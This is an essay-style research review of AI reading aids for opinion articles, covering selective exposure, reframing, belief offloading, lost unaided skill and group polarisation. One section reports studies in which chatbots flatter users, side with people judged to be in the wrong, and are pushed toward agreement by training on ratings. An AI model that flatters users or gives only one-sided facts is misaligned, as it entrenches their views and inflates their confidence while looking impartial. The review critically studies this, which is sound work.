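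The figure of 52 per cent probably overstates how much people read from the other side in the debate, because it adjusts for the number of characters on each side. If someone picks three characters who agree with them and two who don't, and reads all five equally, the measure gives 50 per cent, although only 40 per cent of what they read came from the other side. On average, people picked nearly one more ally than opponent. The analysis also excluded sessions in which people read only one side, which in the debate were sessions where they had picked only allies.

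People who picked more opponents changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). Meeting opponents may have changed their minds, or people open to changing their minds may have picked more opponents.

The debate's one possible advantage was with people who tend to favour information that confirms their views. A questionnaire sorted people into three levels of this tendency. With the two columns, people with a stronger tendency spent less of their reading time on the other side. This pattern almost disappeared in the debate, which Shi and colleagues call a buffering effect, but the evidence for it is weak (p = 0.085 for reading time and p = 0.15 for the number of times people's eyes rested on the text).

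The result may also be less welcome than it sounds, because the gap may have closed mainly through the least biased people reading less of the other side. If the three levels are scored from 1 to 3, the published estimates imply that the debate lowered the other side's share of reading time from about 58 to 52 per cent among the least biased people, and raised it from about 51 to 52 per cent among the most biased.

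The main lesson for an AI reading aid is probably that readers who choose the characters themselves may pick few or no opponents. An aid could instead start with a strong opponent and let readers remove it, so that they still have a choice but need some effort to avoid opposing views.

### Chatbots that agree

Readers can also avoid counter-arguments by choosing software that never makes any. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared sycophantic chatbots with disagreeable ones in three experiments with 3,285 people. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. It validated their views on gun control, questioned them, or discussed gun control without special instructions. A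 control group talked to it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal health care.

Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They also made people more likely to rate themselves above average in qualities such as intelligence and empathy. Disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme and less certain, but people enjoyed them less and preferred the sycophantic ones when given the choice.

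Accounts of the paper differ on whether disagreeable chatbots made attitudes less extreme. The first version found no such effect, and Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise* reports that result. The version that appears to be the latest found that attitudes did become less extreme. That finding fits better with the other experiments on AI persuasion, in which arguing against people's views usually made those views more moderate.

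The increase in certainty is harder to reconcile with the earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 didn't detectably strengthen people's views. The reason for the difference isn't clear, but Rathje and colleagues covered four topics and four models, so their result is unlikely to depend on one unusual chatbot.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts for their side, while others only agreed or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in how extreme and certain people's views were, and validation accounted for most of the enjoyment. A summary from an AI reading aid could therefore entrench readers' views even without compliments, if it gave only the facts on their side.

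People also judged bias by whether the chatbot agreed with them, seeing sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. In Sharma and colleagues' second experiment, people likewise noticed the slant of a chatbot that opposed them but rated one that shared their view as hardly more biased than a neutral one. This makes it hard for readers to choose a trustworthy aid by trying a few, because the one that seems fairest may just be the one that agrees with them. An aid that challenges them may also lose some influence, because people who suspect a chatbot of bias change their minds less.

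### Why agreement pays

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied personal disputes instead of politics. They first gave 11 language models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's users had judged each of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases on average.

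Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects of this behaviour. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed what they had done or didn't. Those who got the endorsement felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were less willing to apologise or make amends.

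Across the experiments, people also rated sycophantic replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality, trusted their source 6 to 9 per cent more, and rated themselves about 13 per cent more likely to return to it. These are differences in average ratings, and nobody counted how many people came back.

Cheng and colleagues offer two explanations for the preference. People like to think of themselves as decent and fair, and agreement lets them do so without changing anything. Many also mistake agreement for impartiality, and participants often called a chatbot "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. It is less clear how much of the preference comes from liking agreement and how much from disliking criticism, because the experiments had no neutral chatbot. The researchers had found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

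This preference gives companies a commercial reason to build agreeable software, and it can make their products more agreeable even if nobody intends to flatter users. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of the models' answers. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives this training as one reason chatbots are so agreeable. If raters prefer answers that agree with them, the training rewards agreement. Companies may then choose between two versions of a product by comparing how satisfied users are and how many return, which will tend to favour the more agreeable version. A company that chose the less agreeable version could lose customers to a competitor.

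Cheng and colleagues conclude that the market is unlikely to solve the problem, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. But some buyers have reasons to want disagreement. A school might pay for an aid because it makes pupils answer objections, and an investor loses money by believing a flattering analysis. People also don't seem to dislike every kind of opposing view, judging by the votes for Chen and colleagues' search engine.

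People probably find it more unpleasant to be told they are wrong than to see that others disagree with a columnist, so a margin note may put them off less than a chatbot that disagrees with them. Readers who share the columnist's view would still welcome the note least, although they are the ones who would find something new in it.

A gentler aid might do more good overall if more people kept using it. Suppose, for illustration, that a blunt aid shifts its regular users' opinions by 3 points, but only 10 per cent of those who try it continue, while a gentler one shifts opinions by 2 points and keeps 20 per cent. The average shift among everyone who tried each aid is 0.3 points for the blunt one and 0.4 for the gentler one. A developer who measured opinion shifts only among current users would pick the blunt aid, while one who measured only retention might keep softening the aid until it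 no longer challenged anyone.

People's tastes may also change as they use AI. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues) reports five studies with 3,075 people, one lasting three weeks. Sycophantic AI made people feel supported straight away, but over time they became less satisfied with their real relationships and expected to need more effort to feel understood by the people closest to them. These studies concerned personal advice, so they can't show that users of agreeable chatbots become less tolerant of political disagreement, but whether they do would be worth testing.

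### Making the other side easier to accept

Urging people to look at the other side may not help much. Rieger, Shaheen and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Healthy Engagement with Online Debates*, showed 212 people with strong opinions a page of 18 comments on a topic such as capital punishment. Some also got a summary of the arguments on both sides, with a message encouraging them to read it. For some people, this message was tailored to the kind of persuasion that usually works on them. Neither the summary nor the messages improved people's memory of the opposing arguments. But even without help, people remembered opposing arguments about as well as supporting ones, so there may have been little bias to correct.

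A friendlier tone might make disagreement easier to take. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 804 people, who imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that was either warm or neutral. When the reply was warm, whether it was approving or disapproving made less difference to how much people trusted the adviser's integrity. Warmth had no detectable effect on how they rated the quality of the reply or whether they would return.

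Changing how an argument is framed looks more promising. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to rewrite ten opinion headlines and their subheadings from the liberal channel MSNBC. They chose headlines that conservatives had found especially untrustworthy. The first experiment changed only emotive words, for instance replacing "attack" with "criticism". The 176 conservative participants saw some headlines in their original form and others softened. The changes did not significantly affect how much participants trusted a headline, whether they thought it told the whole story, or how open they were to considering its perspective.

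In the second experiment, the model could rephrase whole sentences to suit "a conservative communication style". One original headline read "Trump's new attack on the Civil Rights Act is a license to discriminate". The model's version called the attack a "recent stance" that was "viewed as permitting discrimination". This time, the 176 conservatives trusted the rewritten headlines 0.37 points more on a seven-point scale. Across all 348 participants, about half of them liberals, openness to the article's perspective rose by 0.19 points. Liberals also trusted the rewritten headlines slightly more and didn't react against the changes.

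The gains were largest among people with little trust in the media, which is encouraging because they are often the hardest to reach. But the gains were small, and participants saw only headlines and subheadings. Saying one is open to a perspective is also easier than reading a whole article from the other side.

The rewriting may have worked partly because it changed what the headlines claimed. "Is a license to discriminate" is an accusation, while "viewed as permitting discrimination" only reports that some people make it. The model had instructions to preserve every fact, but when 88 other conservatives compared the two versions, they saw a change in the factual claims in 38 per cent of their judgements, compared with 24 per cent for the word swaps. Readers may reasonably trust a headline more when it claims less, but if the original accusation was accurate, the softer version tells them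 less about what happened.

An AI reading aid that rewrote its rebuttals for each audience would carry the same risk. It could describe job losses in terms that a trade unionist would accept, for example, but it should not change the number of jobs lost or the strength of the claim. A link to the original wording would let readers check.

Developers would also need to test such changes on real people, because tests on simulated readers alone could lead them to conclude that swapping a few words is enough. Feroz and Kunst had o3-mini play each conservative in the first experiment, using that person's age, gender, race and survey answers. The simulated readers trusted the headlines with softened words significantly more, by 0.27 points, and five other models also predicted benefits that the real readers didn't show.

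## Whether the aid makes readers think or thinks for them

Readers who open a rebuttal can think it through or simply accept it, and a survey of their opinions may not show which they did.

### What counts as belief offloading

Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, define belief offloading as using something outside oneself to form, keep or revise a belief, whether or not one intends to. They give three conditions for offloading a belief onto an AI system:

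- Dependence: the person adopts the belief at least partly because of how the system presented or recommended it, and doesn't just use the system to look something up.
- Commitment: the person goes on to reason from the belief or act on it.
- Persistence: the person's later thinking and actions stay in line with what the system originally wrote.

Their example is a newcomer to Cambridge who asks a chatbot where to buy groceries. It suggests Waitrose, an upmarket chain. The newcomer keeps shopping there and comes to identify with its customers, although the newcomer's values would have led them to the cheaper Aldi. If the chatbot had instead compared the shops' prices and distances, and the newcomer had chosen Aldi, they would have offloaded only the search.

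The paper is inconsistent about whether a belief must meet all three conditions to count as offloaded. The formal definition requires all three, but in the discussion that follows, the first two may be enough, and persistence marks when the belief becomes settled. The strict version seems more useful. Under the looser one, a reader who repeats a rebuttal at lunch and forgets it by evening has offloaded a belief, which would make offloading too common to be worth concern.

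Offloading memory or calculation is different from offloading beliefs because people hand over only information or a procedure. Someone who saves their passwords in a browser may forget them, but a password doesn't commit them to any view of the world. People defend their beliefs, act on them and infer other things from them, so one false belief can lead to others. For example, a reader who accepts an aid's false claim that a newspaper invents its figures will probably discount everything that newspaper reports afterwards.

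Belief offloading is harder to distinguish from ordinary trust in testimony, which means believing something because another person says so. Guingrich and colleagues argue that a human speaker passes on a belief, whereas an AI system generates or frames a claim in a way the user wouldn't have reached alone. But an accountant who explains a tax rule also frames it in a way the client wouldn't have reached alone, and the paper's general definition allows the outside resource to be a person or an institution. A more convincing difference is that human speakers usually believe what they say and risk their reputation if it is false, while readers can assume neither about a model that will write a rebuttal to any claim on request.

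A person can also meet the three conditions whether or not they had good reason to trust the source. A reader who has checked an aid's past rebuttals and relies on it for a statistic can meet all three, even though trusting others with good reason counts towards a person's autonomy on the graded account. Belief offloading is therefore a problem mainly when readers have no good reason for their trust.

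### Copying a rebuttal and improving on it

In the earlier minimum-wage example, the aid replied that the study behind the column's jobs figure left out firms with several branches. If Ana copies this reply word for word into a message to a friend, repeats it for months and votes accordingly, she meets all three conditions.

Ben reads the same reply and looks up the study. He finds that it includes a separate analysis of the larger firms with the same result, so the aid's objection fails. But he notices that the study counted jobs for only three months after the change, which may be too short to separate lasting losses from seasonal ones. This objection is better than the aid's, and Ben wouldn't have found it without the aid. But he rejected the aid's objection, so his later thinking doesn't conform to it, and the definition rightly excludes him.

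Cara is a harder case because she also looks up the study and finds that it did leave out those firms before she accepts the rebuttal. The aid's reply caused her belief, she acts on that belief, and she continues to agree with what the aid wrote. She therefore meets the three conditions for offloading her belief, just as Ana does, although she checked it and Ana didn't. The conditions cover where a belief came from and what it leads to, but don't adequately cover the person's reasons for keeping it.

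Guingrich and colleagues also distinguish between delegating and offloading. People who delegate have the system do the research but make the final decision themselves, whereas people who offload endorse a claim mainly because the system's output supports it. One way to tell the two groups apart would be to inform readers that the aid has withdrawn its rebuttal. Ana would then have no reason left for her view, while Cara could reply that the study still leaves out the firms.

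### Writing the other side's case

Readers can also come up with a counter-argument themselves. In 1984 Lord, Lepper and Preston tested a technique called "consider the opposite", using conflicting death penalty studies like those that had made biased assimilation famous. They told some students to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They told others to ask themselves, at each step, whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had reached the opposite result. The second instruction corrected the bias better. One likely reason is that most people already think they are being fair, while the question gives them something specific to do.

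An aid could put that question beside any statistic. It wouldn't risk writing a bad rebuttal, but readers who know little about the subject might be unable to answer the question.

Research on persuasion gives some reason to expect that people are persuaded more, and for longer, by arguments they produce themselves than by arguments they receive. In classroom debates, students who had to argue against their own position became less polarised. But the advantage shrinks when the arguments are hard to think of. *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation* (Zhu, Naqvi et al., 2026) tested whether the advantage holds when the opponent is an AI.

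In the study, 527 Democrats and Republicans argued about a political issue, such as postal voting or oil and gas drilling. 469 of them argued with a chatbot based on GPT-5.1, typically for about 16 minutes, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Some had to defend their own view, and others had to argue against it. The chatbot always argued the opposite side from the person, and either debated to win or looked for common ground. Some people were offered a £1 bonus for arguing well.

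Defending one's own view reduced polarisation more than playing devil's advocate did, though the researchers had expected the opposite. It did more to narrow the gap between how people rated those who agreed with them and those who disagreed (d = 0.21), and it moved their opinions further towards the other side (d = 0.20). Both differences are small.

The comparison with the essays helps explain this. People who defended their own view changed their opinions more if they argued with the chatbot than if they wrote alone (d = 0.43). They also reported much more empathy in the moment, the feeling that they understood the other side's perspective (d = 0.74). Devil's advocates reported less empathy when arguing with the chatbot than when writing an essay (d = 0.53), and the chatbot made no detectable difference to how they rated their opponents. Zhu and colleagues suggest that hearing a knowledgeable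 chatbot defend what these people really believed discouraged them from reconsidering it.

So the main result doesn't show that receiving counter-arguments works better than producing them. The devil's advocates produced arguments against their own view but received arguments for it, which may have cancelled out the effect of producing them. The essay isolates the effect of producing arguments, but only 58 people were divided between two essay tasks, so comparisons with it are rough. About 17 per cent of the people who played devil's advocate with the chatbot failed to argue the side they were given, which probably made the exercise look less effective than it is.

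The devil's advocates' ratings of their opponents improved more when the chatbot looked for common ground than when it tried to win (d = 0.26). People defending their own view responded similarly to both styles. The bonus slightly increased the devil's advocates' empathy but didn't improve their ratings of their opponents.

Two weeks later, 350 participants returned to argue about a new topic. Between the sessions, the devil's advocates' general tendency to take other people's perspectives had risen slightly (by 0.17 standard deviations of the change), although it hadn't risen during the first session. Zhu and colleagues compare this to the "sleeper effect", in which a message becomes more persuasive after people forget their reason for discounting it. The devil's advocates may have forgotten the chatbot's arguments sooner than their own. But the researchers hadn't planned this analysis,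 a third of the participants had dropped out, and the comparison group of essay writers had only ten people. Over the whole study, general empathy didn't change significantly among people who argued with the chatbot, whichever side they argued.

The benefits of defending one's own view were also limited. Opinions on issues outside the conversation didn't change, and the gap in how people rated allies and opponents had widened again by the second session, though the question was then about a new issue. Support for democratic norms fell relative to the essay writers (d = 0.35). This fall may be less serious than it looks, because 44 per cent of participants' answers beforehand were already at the top of the scale and couldn't rise.

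The results with devil's advocates suggest that a reading aid that asks readers to write an objection to a column they agree with shouldn't immediately defend the column. It could let them finish, then help them strengthen the objection or add one they missed.

### Answering before the software does

Several recent designs ask people to think before consulting the AI. *LLM-based In-situ Thought Exchanges for Critical Paper Reading* reports some of the most encouraging results. For two weeks, 46 students read six short research papers and answered at least 18 questions about them. They wrote an answer, then revised their answer after receiving feedback. In two of the three groups, either one AI agent or several assessed the answer from the viewpoint of other academic disciplines. The third group got only a fixed reminder to improve their answer.

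Before and after the two weeks, the students answered questions on a paper they hadn't seen. Four doctoral students graded the answers without knowing which test they came from. Scores rose substantially in both groups that had used agents (d = 1.18 with one agent and 1.28 with several, relative to each group's own earlier scores), but did not rise significantly in the group that got reminders. The first test involved no agents and the second followed the same procedure, so the second seems to have measured what students could do unaided.

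Each group had only about 15 students, so the true size of the benefit is uncertain. The reminder was also a weak comparison, and several students complained that it never responded to what they had written. A human tutor, or a model answer to compare with their own, might have helped as much as the agents did. Four of the 15 students who used several agents found the agents' comments nitpicking, and one said that every reply took the form "Yes, but", even when the answer had already covered the point. The students with a single agent didn't make this complaint.

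The benefit of thinking first may depend on having enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to act as city councillors. A company that had polluted the local water offered to deal with the problem if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying reliability and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. Some could ask a chatbot about the documents throughout, some only in the first third of that time, some only in the last third, and some not at all.

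The essay score mainly counts valid arguments, references to documents and judgements of the documents' reliability, minus errors. One-sidedness is the difference between the number of arguments for and against the deal. The recall score counts how many of the seven documents people could summarise from memory afterwards.

| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | One-sidedness, 30 minutes | Recall, 30 minutes |
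|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 3.79 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 3.34 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 3.42 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 4.41 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, people did better if they had the chatbot from the start than if they got it at the end. With 30 minutes the order reversed, but no difference in essay score between individual groups was statistically significant. Two other results with 30 minutes were clearer. People who had the chatbot throughout remembered less than people who never had it, and people who got it late wrote less one-sided essays than people who never had it, with about as many arguments. Those who had it only for the first third then had 20 minutes to work alone, as long as the late group had, but didn't seem to benefit from it.

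It is less clear that the more balanced essays show better thinking. Of the 48 people who had the chatbot late in the longer task, 15 became less one-sided while using it. Eight of these had written only arguments against the deal, then added about two each in favour that the chatbot had also listed. One asked it whether to accept the company's $19 million offer, and afterwards wrote that accepting would bring the city financial relief. People who have already read the documents and taken a position can at least judge such a point, but an essay can't show whether they did.

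The essays also suggest that looking for copied text would be a poor way to detect belief offloading. In the groups with a chatbot, 4 to 15 per cent of people pasted its words into their essays, but 64 to 94 per cent wrote sentences that overlapped with its wording. Some of that overlap must come from the documents, which both the participants and the chatbot used.

Zahra, He and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Thinking with Generative AI*, tried a think-first routine for a semester with 14 students on a statistics course. The students worked on a problem alone, discussed it with ChatGPT and then reported what had shifted in their thinking. By the end they felt more confident about every part of statistics the researchers asked about, but their scores on a standard test of critical thinking didn't change significantly. Their average percentile went from 36.1 to 35.9 for evaluating arguments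 and from 44.4 to 36.7 for drawing conclusions, though with so few students the larger drop could easily be chance. The students also didn't rate themselves as better at recognising and resisting AI's influence on them.

Most of the students used ChatGPT to validate their work rather than to discuss it. About 22 per cent of their messages were general requests to improve something, and 12 per cent raised a deeper conceptual question. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how the routine compares with ordinary teaching. It does show that students who are asked to think first won't necessarily use the second step to test their ideas.

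Software can enforce the first step by withholding help until the user has written something. In *Promoting Critical Thinking With Domain-Specific Generative AI Provocations*, von Davier, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe two tools they built to work this way, one for interpreting paintings and one for finding privacy risks in AI products. The art tool might prompt viewers to consider whether their interpretation changes on learning that the artist worked during a revolution. Some users enjoyed these prompts, but others were frustrated because they expected the software to give them the answer.

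Other users wanted to develop their own ideas before consulting the AI, but some of them then made little use of the features meant to reveal their blind spots. These observations come from about a dozen users of each tool, but they suggest that people who have just worked out an opinion may be less inclined to look for what is wrong with it. A reading aid might therefore ask for the reader's own objection first and then automatically show one that the reader hadn't thought of.

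### With the aid switched off

An aid can improve people's performance while they use it without making them better at judging arguments on their own, and it may make them worse. To find out, researchers need to test people without the aid, preferably on new material and with a comparison group that never had it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind. In the one closest to a reading aid, people answered five reading comprehension questions from practice material for the SAT, an American university entrance test. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed it without warning and set three more questions. Among the 168 people in the analysis, those who had used the AI answered 76 per cent of these three questions correctly, compared with 89 per cent for those who had worked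 alone (d = 0.42). The AI group also skipped more questions, 8 per cent against 1 per cent.

The people who worked alone had practised on five questions, which may explain part of the gap. The others may also have tried less hard because they were annoyed at losing the AI without warning. About 13 minutes is a short time for a skill to decay, so the result probably reflects missed practice and lower motivation more than lost ability. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect would last even a few hours.

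How people use the AI may matter as much as whether they have it. In a larger experiment on fractions, participants who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems unaided. Those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76 per cent, about the same as the 77 per cent in the group without AI. This gap gives only limited support to aids that prompt readers instead of telling them what to think, because participants chose for themselves how to use the AI. Those who had access to it but did not use it did best, at 89 per cent. They had no more help than the group without AI, so their higher score suggests that more capable or more motivated people chose not to use it. Those who asked only for hints may also have been more capable or motivated, though to a lesser degree.

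Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested judgement over a longer period. For a month, 67 people judged whether news headlines and their pictures were real or fake, and discussed their answers with GPT-4o, which used much the same method as the conversations that weaken belief in conspiracy theories. Accuracy rose by 21 per cent on average during the conversations. But people's unaided accuracy on new items, tested straight after the conversations, was 15.3 per cent lower in week 4 than at the beginning.

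This result is worrying, but it may not mean that people lost the skill. They also judged items before each conversation, and that accuracy didn't change significantly over the month. A real loss of ability should have shown up there too. The fall after the conversations might come from tiredness, or from people getting used to the AI's help and making less effort once it ended. Everyone in the study used the AI, so we can't tell how much accuracy would have fallen without it. Still, there was no evidence from either test that a month of good explanations had taught people to spot fakes.

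People may also fail to notice how little they have learned. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), players with AI help averaged about 27 of 64 discs at the end of a round of a board game, against 22 for players without it. In later rounds without help, they had no reliable advantage but rated their success more highly than the other group did. A reader who has spent weeks reading an aid's good rebuttals might likewise overestimate how well they can criticise an article alone.

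None of these unaided tests involved political opinion articles. ArguMentor's readers scored higher with the aid, but nobody tested them afterwards without it. Zhu and colleagues measured people's attitudes after the conversation, not whether they had become better at judging an argument. In several experiments on AI persuasion, researchers contacted people again weeks later, but asked about the same belief the AI had argued against. A lasting change reasonably counts as a success, but it is also one of the conditions of belief offloading, so it could come from people who understood the argument or from people who just adopted its conclusion.

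Researchers could test whether an aid makes readers think or thinks for them by giving one group an aid that shows rebuttals, another an aid that asks for their own objection first, and a third no aid. After a month, all three groups would read columns on unfamiliar subjects without an aid, some soundly argued and some flawed, and say which claims they doubted and why. A second test some weeks later would show whether any difference lasted.

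## What happens to groups whose members use the same aid

Most of the experiments described so far tested people one at a time. But people also discuss what they read, often with others who share their politics. A popular AI reading aid would give everyone in such a group the same rebuttals, which could stop the group from drifting to an extreme or lead all its members into the same mistake.

### Why like-minded groups drift

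Research on group polarisation began in 1961, when James Stoner, a master's student at MIT, noticed that groups made riskier decisions than their members had made alone. Participants in early studies decided, for example, how good a new company's chances of success had to be before an engineer should leave a secure job for it. Psychologists later found that groups whose members lean towards caution become more cautious. Political opinions can shift in the same way. In *The Law of Group Polarization*, Sunstein (1999) gives the example of opponents of the minimum wage, who are likely to oppose it even more after talking to each other.

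According to the pooled-arguments account, members become more extreme because they learn from one another. If most of them favour a plan, most of the arguments they bring will favour it too, and each member will hear some of these for the first time. According to the social comparison account, members become more extreme because they want the rest of the group to think well of them. Someone who mildly supports remote work, for example, finds that their colleagues support it too and takes a slightly stronger position to fit in or stand out. This can happen even if nobody offers a new argument.

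Both accounts predict the same result for a group that leans one way, but different results for a group that is evenly split. If people mainly compare themselves with their own side, the two halves should move apart. If they mainly learn from arguments, the halves should move closer, because each knows things the other doesn't. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* reports two experiments with 455 students in which the halves moved much closer together. The usual shift towards an extreme also appeared, but it was relatively small. The halves converged less on popular topics, presumably because the students had already heard most of the arguments.

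This result supports the pooled-arguments explanation but doesn't rule out social comparison. In 1977 Glenn Sanders and Robert Baron argued that people shift their positions because they compare themselves with others, and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization* replies that arguments are enough to explain the findings. Daniel Isenberg's 1986 review found substantial evidence for both causes.

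Repetition may also make groups more extreme. Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995) varied how often group members talked about an issue and how often they heard others talk about it. Repeatedly stating a view made people more extreme, especially in groups whose members repeated each other's arguments. An aid that gives a whole group the same ready-made sentences could increase this repetition.

### Why moderated groups often avoid it

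Deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed, survey a random sample of people before and after they discuss an issue. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll that brought 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. The participants had rated 47 policy proposals from 0 to 10. They discussed the proposals in groups of about 13, with trained moderators and briefing materials that gave the strongest arguments on each side, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with each other. A control group of 844 people answered the same survey questions without attending.

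Democrats and Republicans were sharply divided on 26 of the proposals. By the end, their average positions had moved closer on 22 of them. In 19 cases the change was statistically significant or put both parties on the same side. Participants also felt 13 to 14 points warmer towards the opposing party on a 100-point scale, while the control group's feelings hardly changed.

One of the 26 proposals was to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour. Support among Democrats fell from 82 to 59 per cent, and opposition among Republicans rose from 63 to 71 per cent. The gap between the parties' average ratings still shrank, from 5.05 to 3.77 points, because the Democrats moved further. The two parties can therefore converge while one of them becomes more extreme, and the convergence doesn't show which party was closer to the truth about jobs or wages.

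Fishkin and colleagues focused on the 26 proposals because the parties were so divided on them, and extreme answers tend to become less extreme when people are asked again. But the control group barely moved, so this tendency can't explain much of the change. The parties moved significantly closer together on only five of the other 21 proposals.

The design works against both classic causes of group polarisation. The briefing materials add arguments a group might not have thought of, and the moderators make sure people discuss them. Participants never vote by show of hands, and they give their final opinions in a confidential questionnaire, so they have less reason to seek the group's approval.

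Other deliberative polls have had results like the one in Dallas. *Deliberative Distortions?*, by Luskin, Sood and colleagues, combined data from 21 deliberative polls, covering 372 small groups, most of which discussed several issues. A group's average opinion moved towards the nearer extreme in 45 per cent of cases, and the average movement was about 2 per cent of the scale towards the middle. The typical participant moved by about a fifth of the scale, but these movements mostly cancelled out. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) suggests that people in such discussions take up well-reasoned arguments selectively, and that standard measures of polarisation may miss the resulting changes.

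However, the organisers assigned people to groups at random, so most groups probably included people from both sides. The polls are therefore weak evidence about how balanced materials would affect a group of friends who already agree. Sunstein (2000) accepts that Fishkin's groups don't systematically polarise, and attributes this to their unusual setting and the materials they receive.

An AI reading aid can supply the materials but not the rest of the setting. According to Fishkin and colleagues, in polls that tested the parts separately, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. This result is hard to reconcile with the earlier gun-control experiment, in which balanced facts alone made people more moderate, though the researchers paid participants to study those facts.

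Some of the changes in opinion from Dallas faded, but *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* found that about a year later the participants differed from the control group in their voting intentions and behaviour. It attributes these differences to greater political engagement.

### Three colleagues and a shared aid

Suppose three colleagues are considering a plan to let everyone work from home on Fridays. Each knows two arguments for the plan that the others don't, and all three know the same argument against it. When they meet and share their arguments, each goes from knowing two for and one against to knowing six for and one against, so they become keener on the plan.

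Nobody has reasoned badly. If the arguments are sound and there are no others, the colleagues should be more confident after the meeting. But they may know so few objections because the people who would have raised them weren't at the meeting.

Now suppose that all three read an article about working from home, and an aid gives them the same three further objections. Together they see six arguments for and four against, so the arguments still favour the plan, but much less clearly. The aid also changes what they think before the meeting, because each person sees two arguments for and four against. The table also includes an aid that gives each person one objection the others don't get.

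| What the aid provides | Each person alone (for–against) | All three together (for–against) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–1 | 6–1 |
| The same three objections for everyone | 2–4 | 6–4 |
| One different objection for each person | 2–2 | 6–4 |

If the colleagues all have the same three objections, they arrive at the meeting opposed to the plan. If they share everything they know, they will leave mildly in favour. But since the 1980s, psychologists have found that groups spend more time on information that everyone has than on information that only one member has. If each colleague mentions only one of their two private arguments, the group hears three arguments for the plan and four against, and may reject it. Social comparison makes this more likely, because people who find that everyone else has doubts have a reason to keep favourable arguments to themselves.

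An aid that gives each person a different objection leaves the colleagues undecided before the meeting, which may encourage them to speak up. But some of the objections might go unmentioned too. Users would also find it harder to compare their experiences and judge whether the aid is fair. This was one of Koralus's worries about personalised nudges.

Counting arguments is a simplification. Hinsz and Davis (1984) found in *Persuasive Arguments Theory, Group Polarization, and Choice Shifts* that groups respond to how persuasive arguments are as well as how many there are. If one of the aid's objections were that the plan broke the firm's contract with its main client, that objection might outweigh all six arguments in favour.

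### When the objections are wrong or slanted

If the aid's three objections are false, the sound arguments still favour the plan by six to one, but the colleagues see six to four. They are also less likely to discover the mistake than if they had read different things, because none of them has a source that contradicts the aid.

Discussion may even make them more confident in the false objections. Glaeser and Sunstein (2007), in *Extremism and Social Learning*, argue that people give too much weight to what others tell them when the information comes from a common source. If the colleagues count each of the aid's objections once for every person who mentions it, they will count three objections as nine, and the plan will seem to have six arguments for it and ten against.

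The aid could also mislead them with objections that are all true. Suppose the colleagues are choosing between working from home and opening a second office, and each option starts with six arguments for and one against. The aid lists three objections to working from home and none to the office, although equally good objections to the office exist. Working from home now has four arguments against it and the office still has one, so they choose the office. Checking the aid's statements one by one wouldn't reveal the problem.

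Shared mistakes do more damage to a group's decisions than to any one member's accuracy. Suppose three colleagues judge claims by majority vote, each is wrong about 20 per cent of claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. The chance that the majority is wrong about a given claim is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or about 10 per cent. If they all repeat an aid that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, each is as accurate as before, but the majority is wrong about twice as often.

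The colleagues would do better to follow a more accurate aid, one that was wrong about only 5 per cent of claims, than to trust their own majority. But a majority of eleven people with unrelated mistakes would be wrong only about 1 per cent of the time, so a group of that size would make more mistakes if everyone followed the aid. These figures exaggerate the harm of sharing an aid, because people who read the same newspapers already make many of the same mistakes.

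### What Washington Post readers saw

A common worry about AI search is the reverse, that people will have less and less information in common. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Washington Post's test of an AI search feature on 37,561 readers in October and early November 2024. All the readers searched the newspaper's archive. For 10,922 of them, an AI answer with links to up to five articles appeared above the ordinary search results.

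Lee and colleagues sorted the articles into 58 topics and treated the 14 that reached the most readers in the control group as shared topics. Readers who got AI answers consumed 69 per cent more information on these topics, and the proportion who saw anything mainly about one of them rose from 37 to 55 per cent. Their attention also spread more widely. Among people who saw at least two articles or answers, the ten most popular topics made up an average of 36.7 per cent of what they consumed, compared with 40.7 per cent in the control group. Both changes could happen together because people consumed more overall.

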